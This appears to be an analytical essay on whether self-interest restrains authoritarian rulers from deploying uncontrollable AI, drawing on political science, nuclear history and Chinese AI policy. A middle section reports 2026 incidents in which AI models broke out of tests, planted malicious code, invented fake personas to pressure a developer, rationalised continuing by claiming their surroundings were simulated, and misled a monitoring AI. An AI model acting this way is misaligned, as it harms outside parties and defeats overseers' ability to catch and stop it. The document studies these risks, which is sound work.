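This would be harder in a regime with strong institutions. Svolik argues that bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee, which meet regularly and follow formal rules, help leaders notice when one of them is taking more than his share of power. Members of such a body would have good reason to keep any one leader from controlling military AI. They might still agree to deploy a system that seemed to serve them all.

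## Do authoritarian states decide as single rational actors?

The earlier model describes one man who knows what he wants, estimates the risk and gives an order that others obey. Most governments are less orderly. The wish to survive can restrain a whole regime only if its rulers consistently put survival ahead of rage and ambition, have usable information about the danger, and control the people who build and run the AI. A cruel or fanatical regime can still meet all three conditions.

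### The debate about rational states

The political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue in their book *How States Think* that most states are rational most of the time. Gluck's critical review, *What Makes a State Rational?* (2023), explains their two tests. A state has rational goals if it puts its own survival first. It has a rational strategy if its policymakers rely on a credible theory of how the world works and settle on a policy through open debate, with a leader choosing if they cannot agree. The tests concern only how leaders reached the decision, not how it turned out.

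Mearsheimer and Rosato examined ten decisions that other scholars often call irrational, including Germany's decisions in the crisis of July 1914 and Japan's decision to attack Pearl Harbor in 1941, and judged all ten rational. They judged four other decisions irrational. Two of these were decisions by democracies: Britain's to run down its army before the Second World War, and America's to invade Iraq in 2003. They defend their judgment of these two in *Thinking Like a State* (2023), an exchange with the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo.

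Even if Mearsheimer and Rosato are right about every case, their work adds little support to the argument that the wish to stay in power keeps dictators from using AI they cannot control. A decision can pass both of their tests for rationality and still destroy the people who made it. Kaiser Wilhelm II lost his throne in the war that Germany entered in 1914, and American forces hanged Tojo Hideki, Japan's prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. Mearsheimer and Rosato are also writing about the survival of the state, which a leader may pursue at the expense of his own.

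Their critics doubt that much open debate takes place. Yarhi-Milo cites experiments by Joshua Kertzer and colleagues in which groups making foreign policy decisions were just as biased as individuals. She adds that dictators often stage a discussion after they have made up their minds. On 21 February 2022, three days before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin held a televised meeting of his Security Council at which every member agreed with him. Mearsheimer and Rosato point out that he had not fired any ministers or top generals over the war. But that would also be true if they were all afraid to object. Gluck notes that many senior officials did not know the invasion was coming.

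Mearsheimer and Rosato also reject the kind of calculation used in the earlier model. They think leaders cannot put probabilities on events in international politics and have to rely on theories instead. Gluck replies that some events are plainly more likely than others, and he is right about most of foreign policy. But Mearsheimer and Rosato have a point about a new kind of AI, because there is no record from which to estimate the odds. A ruler may then act on whichever theory he believes. If he thinks of AI as a weapon, he will worry that a rival will get it first, and if he thinks of it as something that could take power from him, he will worry about building it. Planning for the worst does not settle whether he should build it, because each theory has a different worst case.

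### Bad news that never reaches the ruler

A dictator can make himself ignorant through rational choices. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* sets out a model in which repression lowers the immediate threat to a ruler but increases what he stands to lose later. He therefore prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, which makes him more likely to choose the wrong policy and leads to more repression. Goemans's figures on what happens to leaders after a violent removal suggest why they have so much to lose.

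One of the paper's examples is China's Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise the country rapidly. In 1958 local officials reported huge harvests that did not exist, and the government took grain from the villages based on those reports. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy the next year, Mao dismissed him and continued it. Tens of millions of people starved. Despite an error on this scale, Mao led the Party until he died in 1976.

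Farrell, Newman and Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make autocrats' errors worse by feeding their own ideology back to them. If people are afraid to write what they think, a system trained on their words will learn the official view. A ruler who consults it may mistake its answers for independent confirmation. AI in democracies is biased too, but the people it harms can protest, and officials find out. In an autocracy the bias is more likely to stay hidden, especially from those at the top.

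This is a plausible danger, but AI could also help a ruler get information without relying on his officials. A system that examined satellite photographs of the fields might have contradicted the harvest reports of 1958. This would work only if the system reported what it found, and its developers might well train it not to embarrass the leadership.

News about the AI has to pass through the same channels. An engineer who sees a model evade its restrictions may report to a manager who has promised the ministry a launch date and so has reason to call it a minor fault. Officials might also hide an accident from the public, as they did at Sverdlovsk, and other laboratories would then miss the warning.

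Democracies have this problem too. In January 1986, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching *Challenger* in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the objection. All seven astronauts died. The difference came afterwards, when a commission's public hearings exposed the failure and embarrassed NASA into redesigning the boosters. No shuttle flew again for more than two and a half years.

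### Agencies and companies with their own aims

The person who takes a risk with AI may have much less to lose than the ruler does. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2012), a study of nuclear programmes, mentions that scientists, industrial firms and parts of the armed forces may want such a programme for their own reasons. Groups like these can also have their own reasons to want AI. A company that releases a system early gains customers, and a security agency that deploys one gets a larger budget, while the danger to the regime falls mostly on its leaders.

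The earlier formula can show how far an official's interests may differ from his ruler's. Suppose an official has missed his targets and has a 40 per cent chance of keeping his post. An AI system would raise that chance to 80 per cent if it stayed under control, but he would certainly lose the post if it escaped. He should accept up to a 50 per cent risk of losing control of the system, while the secure ruler he works for would accept about 4 per cent.

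The ruler could threaten the official with prison instead of dismissal. The official would then be more careful before deployment, but would also have more reason to hide the first signs of trouble. Rulers also do not always punish recklessness. The GRU, for example, seems to have kept using the officers behind NotPetya.

Soldiers can endanger a ruler even when they are not seeking profit. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and demanded their removal. On 27 October, while Khrushchev was looking for a way to end the crisis, Soviet officers on the island shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. Two deputy commanders gave the order without asking Moscow, after they failed to reach their commander. President Kennedy's advisers had agreed to bomb an anti-aircraft site if a plane was shot down, but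 Kennedy decided to wait. The Soviet defence minister told the officers only that they had been too hasty.

American agencies have disobeyed their leaders too, as when the CIA kept toxins it had been ordered to destroy, but Congress can investigate them. A dictator usually has to rely on inspectors who report to him, and he may distrust them as much as he distrusts the agency they inspect.

### Accidents that nobody chose

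A regime can also lose control of a system that everyone in the regime wanted to contain. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied accidents involving American nuclear weapons to compare two theories. One holds that an organisation can make dangerous technology very safe through training, discipline and backup systems. The other, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that some accidents are bound to happen when a system is complicated and a fault in one part quickly affects the rest. Sagan expected the first theory to fit the American record better, but found more support for the second.

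One of his examples comes from the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban crisis. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm was connected to other bases in the region, and faulty wiring at Volk Field in Wisconsin made it ring the bell that ordered pilots to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun and ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, but an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

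The alarm was a safety measure, but it created the danger. Developers could make the same mistake with AI. For example, they could give a second AI system access to a confined one to monitor it, and the confined system could escape through that access.

American commanders did not want an accidental war, and their government was more open than the Soviet one, so accidents of this sort are not unique to dictatorships. But secrecy and fear of superiors can make them worse. In October 1960 Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the head of the Soviet rocket forces, was under pressure to test a new missile before the anniversary of the Revolution. When the missile developed faults, he had technicians repair it on the launch pad with its tanks full, and sat nearby to hurry them along. An engine fired, killing him and dozens of others. The government announced that he had died in a plane crash and kept the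 truth secret for almost thirty years. Nedelin surely wanted to live, but he misjudged the danger and nobody around him could make him leave.

### Rulers whose colleagues can remove them

Authoritarian regimes differ in whether anyone can stop the leader. Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him in 1964 partly because he did not control the secret police, and nearly all of them kept their posts afterwards. In a personalist regime, the leader usually chooses the senior officials and the heads of the security forces himself. They expect to fall with him, so they are less likely to act against him even when he is making a disastrous mistake.

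Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, studied how this affects war. She argued that civilian officials who can remove a leader tend to be wary of using force, while the officers in a military junta are more willing to use it. In a personalist regime, the men who reach the top are more likely to be belligerent, and nobody can reliably remove them. She tested this on data from 1946 to 1999 that record whether one country started a military dispute with another in a given year.

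Civilian regimes with a strong elite started no more disputes than democracies did, while juntas and personalist regimes started more. The result for juntas may partly reflect geography, since armies are more likely to seize power where the country's territory is under threat. Weeks found in a later book, *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), that personalist leaders also lose more of their wars but are less likely than other leaders to lose office over a defeat. In the earlier model, such a ruler has a high *v*. If a loss of control over AI resembled a lost war, he would have less reason than a party leader to fear it.

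Way and Weeks asked whether personalist rulers are also more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had mostly compared democracies with dictatorships and found little difference. Way and Weeks measured personal rule with eight questions, such as whether the leader controlled the security forces and whether the ruling committee merely approved his decisions. By this measure Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers, while Khrushchev and Jiang Zemin were not. Historians disagree about when some nuclear programmes began and ended, so Way and Weeks used two lists of dates covering 1946 to 2009.

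| Dates used | Years under personalist rule spent seeking nuclear weapons | Years under all other regimes |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and Way | 7 per cent | 2.1 per cent |
| Jo and Gartzke | 5.4 per cent | 2.7 per cent |

This comparison could mislead if personalist regimes are just slow. Libya, for example, spent 33 years on its programme and never built a bomb. So Way and Weeks also estimated the chance that a country that had not yet started a programme would start one in a given year. In their simplest version, using the first list, this chance was about two and a half times as high under personalist rule. This estimate is less certain than the others because it rests on only 17 programmes, or 15 in the second list. But the main result held when they left out North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Libya one at a time.

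Way and Weeks's explanation is close to Brown and colleagues' argument that a ruler who distrusts his army looks for a substitute. They add that a nuclear programme gives the new military power to scientists, who are unlikely to lead a coup. The published article (2014) makes the same argument. As with Brown and colleagues' results, a dangerous region might explain both the kind of rule and the search for a bomb. Way and Weeks partly allowed for this by counting each country's land borders. Democracies have also wanted the bomb. Five of the ten countries on Way and Weeks's lists that acquired one were democracies at the time (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India).

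McDermott (2023), in *Psychology, Leaders and New Deterrence Dilemmas*, summarises what Vipin Narang and Sagan call the personalist paradox: personalist rulers are more likely to want nuclear weapons but less likely to succeed in building them, because they run weak bureaucracies and reward loyalty over competence. These rulers may not need to build their own AI. They could download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and give it to engineers who are poorly equipped to control it.

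China is hard to classify because its Party has the committees and rules that once helped officials check a leader, but Xi Jinping abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has since purged generals he had promoted. The more personal his rule becomes, the less reassuring the record of other party regimes is.

### Why nuclear weapons have gone unused

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several dictators have had them and some of those dictators cared very little for human life. The If Anyone Builds It website gives the example of North Korea, and Stalin and Mao never used theirs in war either. This is the best historical evidence that rulers of every kind will avoid an action that they expect to destroy them.

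But Kim Jong Un does not need to understand a difficult theory to know what would follow a nuclear attack on Seoul. The destruction of Hiroshima is well known, and an enemy would deliberately retaliate within hours or days. An AI that escaped control would be a danger he had created himself. It might come with no clear warning, experts would have disagreed about it beforehand, and no enemy would have promised to punish him for switching the AI on. Nuclear weapons also protect him without being fired, so he loses little by holding them in reserve.

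North Korea's record looks less reassuring when the decision is whether to acquire a dangerous technology. The government kept its nuclear programme going through sanctions and a famine, largely to keep itself in power. Way and Weeks cite an estimate that it was spending $700 million a year on nuclear weapons, or nearly 2 per cent of its economy. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* observes that Saddam Hussein and Gaddafi both lost their regimes and their lives after ending their nuclear programmes. Other rulers have noticed, and a dictator whom foreign governments asked to give up advanced AI for his own safety might well think of those two.

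North Korea has also accepted some risk of a mistaken launch. A law of September 2022 provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system. This probably refers to standing orders, as in Saddam's Iraq. The law is meant to discourage an attempt to kill Kim, but it also makes it easier for a false report of an attack to trigger a launch that ends his rule.

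### Castro's letter

At least one ruler seems to have been willing to see his country destroyed. On the night of 26 October 1962, Fidel Castro, who expected an American attack within three days, dictated a letter to Khrushchev. He wrote that if the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. The invasion would be the moment to remove the danger for good, "however harsh and terrible the solution would be."

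Khrushchev took this as a proposal to launch a nuclear attack first. He rejected it in a letter of 30 October, saying it would have started a world war in which Cuba would have burned. Castro replied the next day that Khrushchev had misread him. He said he had meant that the Soviet Union should not hesitate once an invasion had begun, not that it should launch a surprise attack in the middle of the crisis. The Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, who had helped Castro with his first letter, later recalled asking him whether he wanted a first strike, and said Castro was reluctant to put it so directly.

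The dispute is mostly about timing. Even on Castro's reading, the Soviet Union would apparently have been the first to use nuclear weapons, in response to a conventional invasion. In 1992 Castro told Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the crisis, that he would have agreed to the use of nuclear weapons even though he knew Cuba would disappear. He may have been exaggerating his courage thirty years later. He may also have written to Khrushchev mainly to strengthen the resolve of an ally who seemed about to give way.

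Taken at face value, the letter counts against the first premise of the argument about dictators. Castro was not gambling for resurrection either, since a nuclear war would not have kept him in office. He seems to have thought that if he was going to lose his country anyway, its destruction could at least serve the revolution elsewhere. Khrushchev, who controlled the missiles, rejected the idea. But the Soviet Union did not face imminent invasion, so we cannot infer from his refusal what he would have done in Castro's place.

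## Can a government tell beforehand that an AI system is beyond its control?

A ruler can avoid an uncontrollable AI system only if somebody recognises that it is uncontrollable before he deploys it, even if he puts his survival first and his officials tell him the truth. In 2026, leading AI companies could not reliably recognise this in their own models, and a government that buys, copies or regulates such models usually knows less about them than the companies do.

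### Why a test can mislead

An AI system that behaves well in tests may not do so in use, because the model responds to the text it receives, including any sign that it is being tested. Tests also leave out some of what makes deployment dangerous. A ministry can see how a system runs a simulated power grid, but it cannot be sure how the system would run a real one without giving it control of one.

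Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American AI-testing non-profit METR, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the tests.

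A test's value depends on the share of dangerous systems it catches. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new system would escape its control in use, and that every safe system would pass its tests. If the tests catch 90 per cent of dangerous systems, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 per cent, well below the 4 per cent that the secure ruler in the earlier model would accept. If they catch only 20 per cent, a pass lowers it to about 8 per cent, and he should still refuse. The tests would have to catch just over 60 per cent for a pass to lower the chance to 4 per cent.

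The ministry has no good way to find out what its tests catch. Developers can deliberately train models to misbehave and check whether their tests detect them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses such experiments in its *Risk Report* (2026). But a model made dangerous on purpose may be easier to catch than one that became dangerous by accident.

Each day that a useful AI system works without trouble looks like evidence that it is safe. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on the fact that the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence against common failures, which would have shown up by then, but much weaker evidence against a failure that occurs only when a system gains new powers, such as control of weapons.

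### The incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software into a public library of code, and 15 outside systems installed it.

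Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. In July Anthropic took this at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It later reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do real harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let it continue, and says it should not have inferred the model's beliefs from its written reasoning.

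An internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. On most reruns, though, it kept attacking, so anyone who saw only the original incident would have overestimated its caution.

Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had pursued aims beyond the exercise. They carried out a task recklessly, which is far from trying to seize power. But they did harm that their operators did not want, and nobody at the company stopped them in time. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic did not discover it until August.

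Other companies had similar cases. Models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly escaped a sealed test environment and broke into another organisation's servers, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Meta also reported that a model had escaped a test and hacked an outside organisation, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The Indian Express described Google's case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

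The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 actions outside the scope of its own test in ten of 122 runs across seven models, Scientific American reports. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of those ten runs, out of 43 that it made, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious run, the model invented people online to press a real software developer into accepting malicious code, but the developer refused. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the model had not escaped.

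AISI's researchers then recreated the test as a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. A ministry that relied on interviewing a model about its intentions could therefore get the right answers and still misjudge what the model would do.

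In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two later models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could a better ability to recognise tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A ministry could hardly settle the question before a launch if two expert organisations cannot settle it after months of work on the same model.

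The main Chinese case is weaker than some headlines suggested. In August researchers said that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had escaped a test environment that AISI designed. Insurance Journal explains that an American company, Frontier Security, ran the test with AISI's free software. AISI was not involved, and said that Frontier had offered no evidence and that the problems came from how Frontier had configured the software. Kimi K3 did not try to break into other companies. Chinese officials who wanted to dismiss the result would have had good grounds.

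### What the developers knew

Anthropic's checks before release did not show that Mythos 5 was capable of such behaviour. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but admits other gaps probably remain.

Anthropic also had a chance to release a safer version of Mythos 5. It trained two versions, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it could not finish a task properly. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on tests of its behaviour, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake. An official choosing between two systems for a security ministry would face the same temptation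 to pick the more usable one when tests do not clearly show that it is more dangerous.

Monitoring during use had weaknesses too. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitoring systems, in which another AI reads a model's actions and reasoning, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's claims about a simulation misled it. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about half. Newer monitors that can halt a model caught the behaviour reliably. But AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

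According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal website, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (behaviour or aims that a developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low" after the incidents. In October, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, examined the company's reasoning in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

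Limited capabilities are reassuring only until models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates such research. Anthropic itself lists the possibility that dangerous abilities could change suddenly as models grow.

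A government could correctly conclude that this year's AI system is too weak to threaten it, build its administration around that system, and then find that next year's upgrade is strong enough to be a threat.

### What could a ministry find out?

METR had better access to Anthropic than most governments would have to a foreign company, but it still could not see everything. The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. For a later study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the study was published, to keep it from competitors. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor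 Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. A ministry in Beijing or Moscow would have to judge from the published evidence alone.

Foreign governments may also learn of an incident late. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May. They say the company disclosed part of this at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August, from METR's investigation, that it was worse than the first announcements had implied. All three campaign against superintelligence, but a delay of two or three months is believable, since Anthropic took seven months to find an incident of its own.

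An authoritarian government has more power over companies at home. It can demand their records, question their engineers and put its own people in their offices, with no court to stop it. But China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, though its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

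A government's power to demand records does not help if nobody has found the important ones. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed one of the four incidents. It then ran an automated scan of about 481 million records, which picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. Its regular monitoring passes about 50 cases a week to human researchers, ai.rud.is reports. A ministry that seized an archive this large would also have to rely on an AI to read it, and would need to know whether it could trust that AI.

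A ministry can download an open-weight model and run any test it likes, so access is not a problem. But open-weight models also leave less time to act on a warning. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. Once a model's weights are public, a government that discovers a danger can forbid its own agencies to use the model but cannot recall the copies.

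A cautious ruler could refuse any AI system that nobody can show to be safe, but he would then have to refuse nearly every powerful new one, including those that would have served him well. If he accepts such systems, he has to rely on an estimate of the risk, which may be far too low.

### Relying on AI a little more each year

A ruler may never face the choice described in the survival argument, whether to switch on a dangerous system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments pay some attention to people's wishes because they need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI does more of this work, governments need people less, and each company and state is under pressure to hand over more to keep up with its competitors.

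Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about humanity in general, but a dictator could lose influence in much the same way. A ministry might first use an AI to draft reports, then have it rank the options in them, and eventually approve whatever it recommends because no official has time to check. Each step would look like a minor administrative improvement, so the ruler would never be asked to decide whether to use an AI that can't be controlled.

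Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical of this scenario if developers find a cheap way to make each AI do what its operator intends. People could then use their own AIs to look after their interests. A dictator could do so better than most, by ordering his AI to tell him whenever he was losing control of a ministry. This is a good argument if the AI obeys, but it should not reassure a ruler whose AI might disobey him.

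A ruler can also reverse a trend that threatens him. From 2020, Xi Jinping sharply reduced the independence of China's largest technology companies, at great cost to their investors. So a government that has started to rely on AI need not continue, though stopping gets harder the longer it waits.

In the earlier model, the secure ruler at first accepts a risk of up to about 4 per cent of losing control of a system that otherwise gives him a 99 per cent chance of staying in power. Suppose that ten years later his tax offices, police and railways cannot function without the system, and switching it off would cut his chance of staying in power to 80 per cent. He will now accept a risk of up to about 19 per cent, although the system makes him no safer than it did at the start. If the risk has grown to 15 per cent, he will therefore keep the system running, even though he would have refused that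 risk at the start.

### Would a smaller accident teach rulers in time?

Optimists can reply that rulers do not need to foresee the danger, because smaller accidents will reveal it before a fatal one happens. Anthropic calls the incidents of 2026 "valuable warning shots", and both OpenAI and Anthropic learned from them without suffering much lasting damage. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing some of their training to work on safety, and that a number of researchers and company leaders came to support a general slowdown. Anthropic also introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment.

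An incident would lead a dictator to give up a useful system only if it convinced him that the AI involved had acted against its operators' wishes, that his own systems could do the same, and that a more capable one could end his rule.

The incidents of 2026 are weak on all of these points. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly cut off from the internet, so governments could conclude that they need better-configured tests. Most of the reported cases involved American companies, so officials elsewhere could blame American carelessness. None of the incidents threatened a government. A ruler could reasonably respond as Soviet leaders did to Sverdlovsk, by ordering better safety equipment and continuing the work.

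An incident may even increase demand for AI. The Straits Times reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company's staff used a Chinese open-weight model to analyse the intrusion. A security ministry that feared similar attacks would have reason to buy more AI to defend itself.

A ruler also learns from a series of harmless escapes that losing control is more likely than he had thought, but that he can survive it. Suppose the secure ruler at first puts the risk of losing control at 2 per cent and expects that losing it would end his rule. Deploying the system gives him a 97 per cent chance of staying in power, compared with 95 per cent without it. After several harmless escapes, he raises his estimate of the risk to 30 per cent but now thinks he would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving one. Deployment still gives him about a 96 per cent chance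 of staying in power, so he goes ahead.

NASA drew a similar lesson before the *Challenger* disaster. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, all of which landed safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers and managers came to treat this damage as an acceptable risk. But all those flights had launched in warmer weather than *Challenger* did.

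The risk of losing control of AI changes whenever a developer releases a more capable model. Ten harmless escapes by systems too weak to threaten a government are weak evidence that an escape by a system strong enough to do so would also be harmless. To judge that risk, a ruler's advisers would have to study what each earlier model tried to do and what would have happened if it had been more capable, rather than how little damage it did.

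## What do authoritarian governments say and do about uncontrolled AI now?

China builds the most capable AI of any authoritarian state, and its leaders have warned publicly that AI could escape human control. If the wish to stay in power restrains dictators, the effect should be easiest to see in China. The government has written rules about the danger, most of them voluntary. Meanwhile, it has kept spreading AI through the economy and has encouraged companies to give their models away. The evidence about Russia, North Korea and Iran is much thinner and mostly concerns weapons.

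### What Chinese leaders say

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. He repeated the call at the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and again when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November. Chinese officials build speeches and documents around the leader's phrases, so the repetition makes it safer for subordinates to raise worries about losing control of AI.

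But the phrase does not commit Xi to holding back any AI. In Shanghai he also encouraged open-source AI and wanted AI to strengthen every industry, according to Xinhua's state commentary on the speech, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) ("Let AI keep improving humanity's well-being and advancing civilisation"). To keep AI safe, he proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. These are ways of using AI within limits, as the earlier model predicts a secure ruler would.

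Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main intelligence and secret police agency. In September he published an essay on AI in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. He named six risks, as Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports:

1. "Hostile forces" use AI to spread political rumours and stir up confrontation, which threatens the country's political system and ideology.
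2. AI makes it faster and cheaper to find weaknesses in software and attack important infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies use AI to gather secrets, and careless users leak data.
4. The United States restricts access to technology, and foreign companies monopolise it.
5. Algorithms make decisions in "social governance", the Party's term for managing society.
6. AI changes how armies fight.

Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of the second risk but did not claim anyone had used them against China. He wanted a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews, faster legislation and more research on chips and basic software, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

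Chen's essay does not mention human extinction, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). She thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* ("Xi's great fear of AI"), similarly finds that the Party worries most about its grip on politics. A security minister's job is to look for enemies, so an official responsible for science might have ranked the risks differently. But Xi would presumably consult Chen, among others, about whether an AI system threatened the regime.

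The strongest warning came two months later in the Party journal *Qiushi*. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published under the name Qingyuan (青原, 2026), said that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It also said that traditional assessments could not predict what advanced AI agents would be able to do, and that no country could handle the danger alone.

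Analysts disagree about how significant this is. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The key term is also ambiguous. Western writers use "intelligence explosion" for AI that rapidly improves itself, but some Chinese readers understand *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发) more loosely, as a burst of progress.

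Sheehan's judgment of the language seems right. *Qiushi*'s editors ran the same passage again on their website on 27 November, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges does global AI governance face?"), which they would probably not have done if the leadership had objected to it. But the warning is one sentence in a long article about international cooperation, and the article's proposals are much milder. Qingyuan wanted firm safety limits but did not ask anyone to slow down, and also wanted industry to have room to experiment. Qingyuan opposed countries that restrict trade in the name of national security, and proposed that governments start by working together on easy subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

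The warning also serves a diplomatic purpose. China has founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Qingyuan praises, and a danger that no country can handle alone gives other countries a good reason to join. The warning may still be sincere, but a Chinese official could endorse it for diplomatic reasons without being willing to give up a useful AI system.

### What the rules require

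Chinese regulators described loss of control well before the *Qiushi* article. In September 2024 the internet regulator oversaw the publication of a national AI safety framework. The framework says it cannot be ruled out that a future AI will obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added that a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in AI's intelligence might come first. It also adopted the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to The Straits Times, an expert commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to protect human survival in case AI escaped human control.

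So the idea that AI might endanger humanity had official approval in China by 2025. *Qiushi* brought it to a more senior audience.

In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting misbehavior by agents, stepping in, blocking it and repairing the damage. Users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), manipulated algorithms and software flaws.

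These demands are sensible, but they leave developers a lot of discretion. An instruction to get better at stopping agents doesn't specify how reliably a developer must be able to stop one before releasing it. A user who has the final say may approve whatever the agent proposes, as officials tend to do when they have no time to check.

On 14 September, the day after Chen's essay, the regulator released a third version of the safety framework. It focuses on agents and on AI that controls machines such as robots, and treats loss of control as a core risk. Martin notes that the framework is guidance without legal force.

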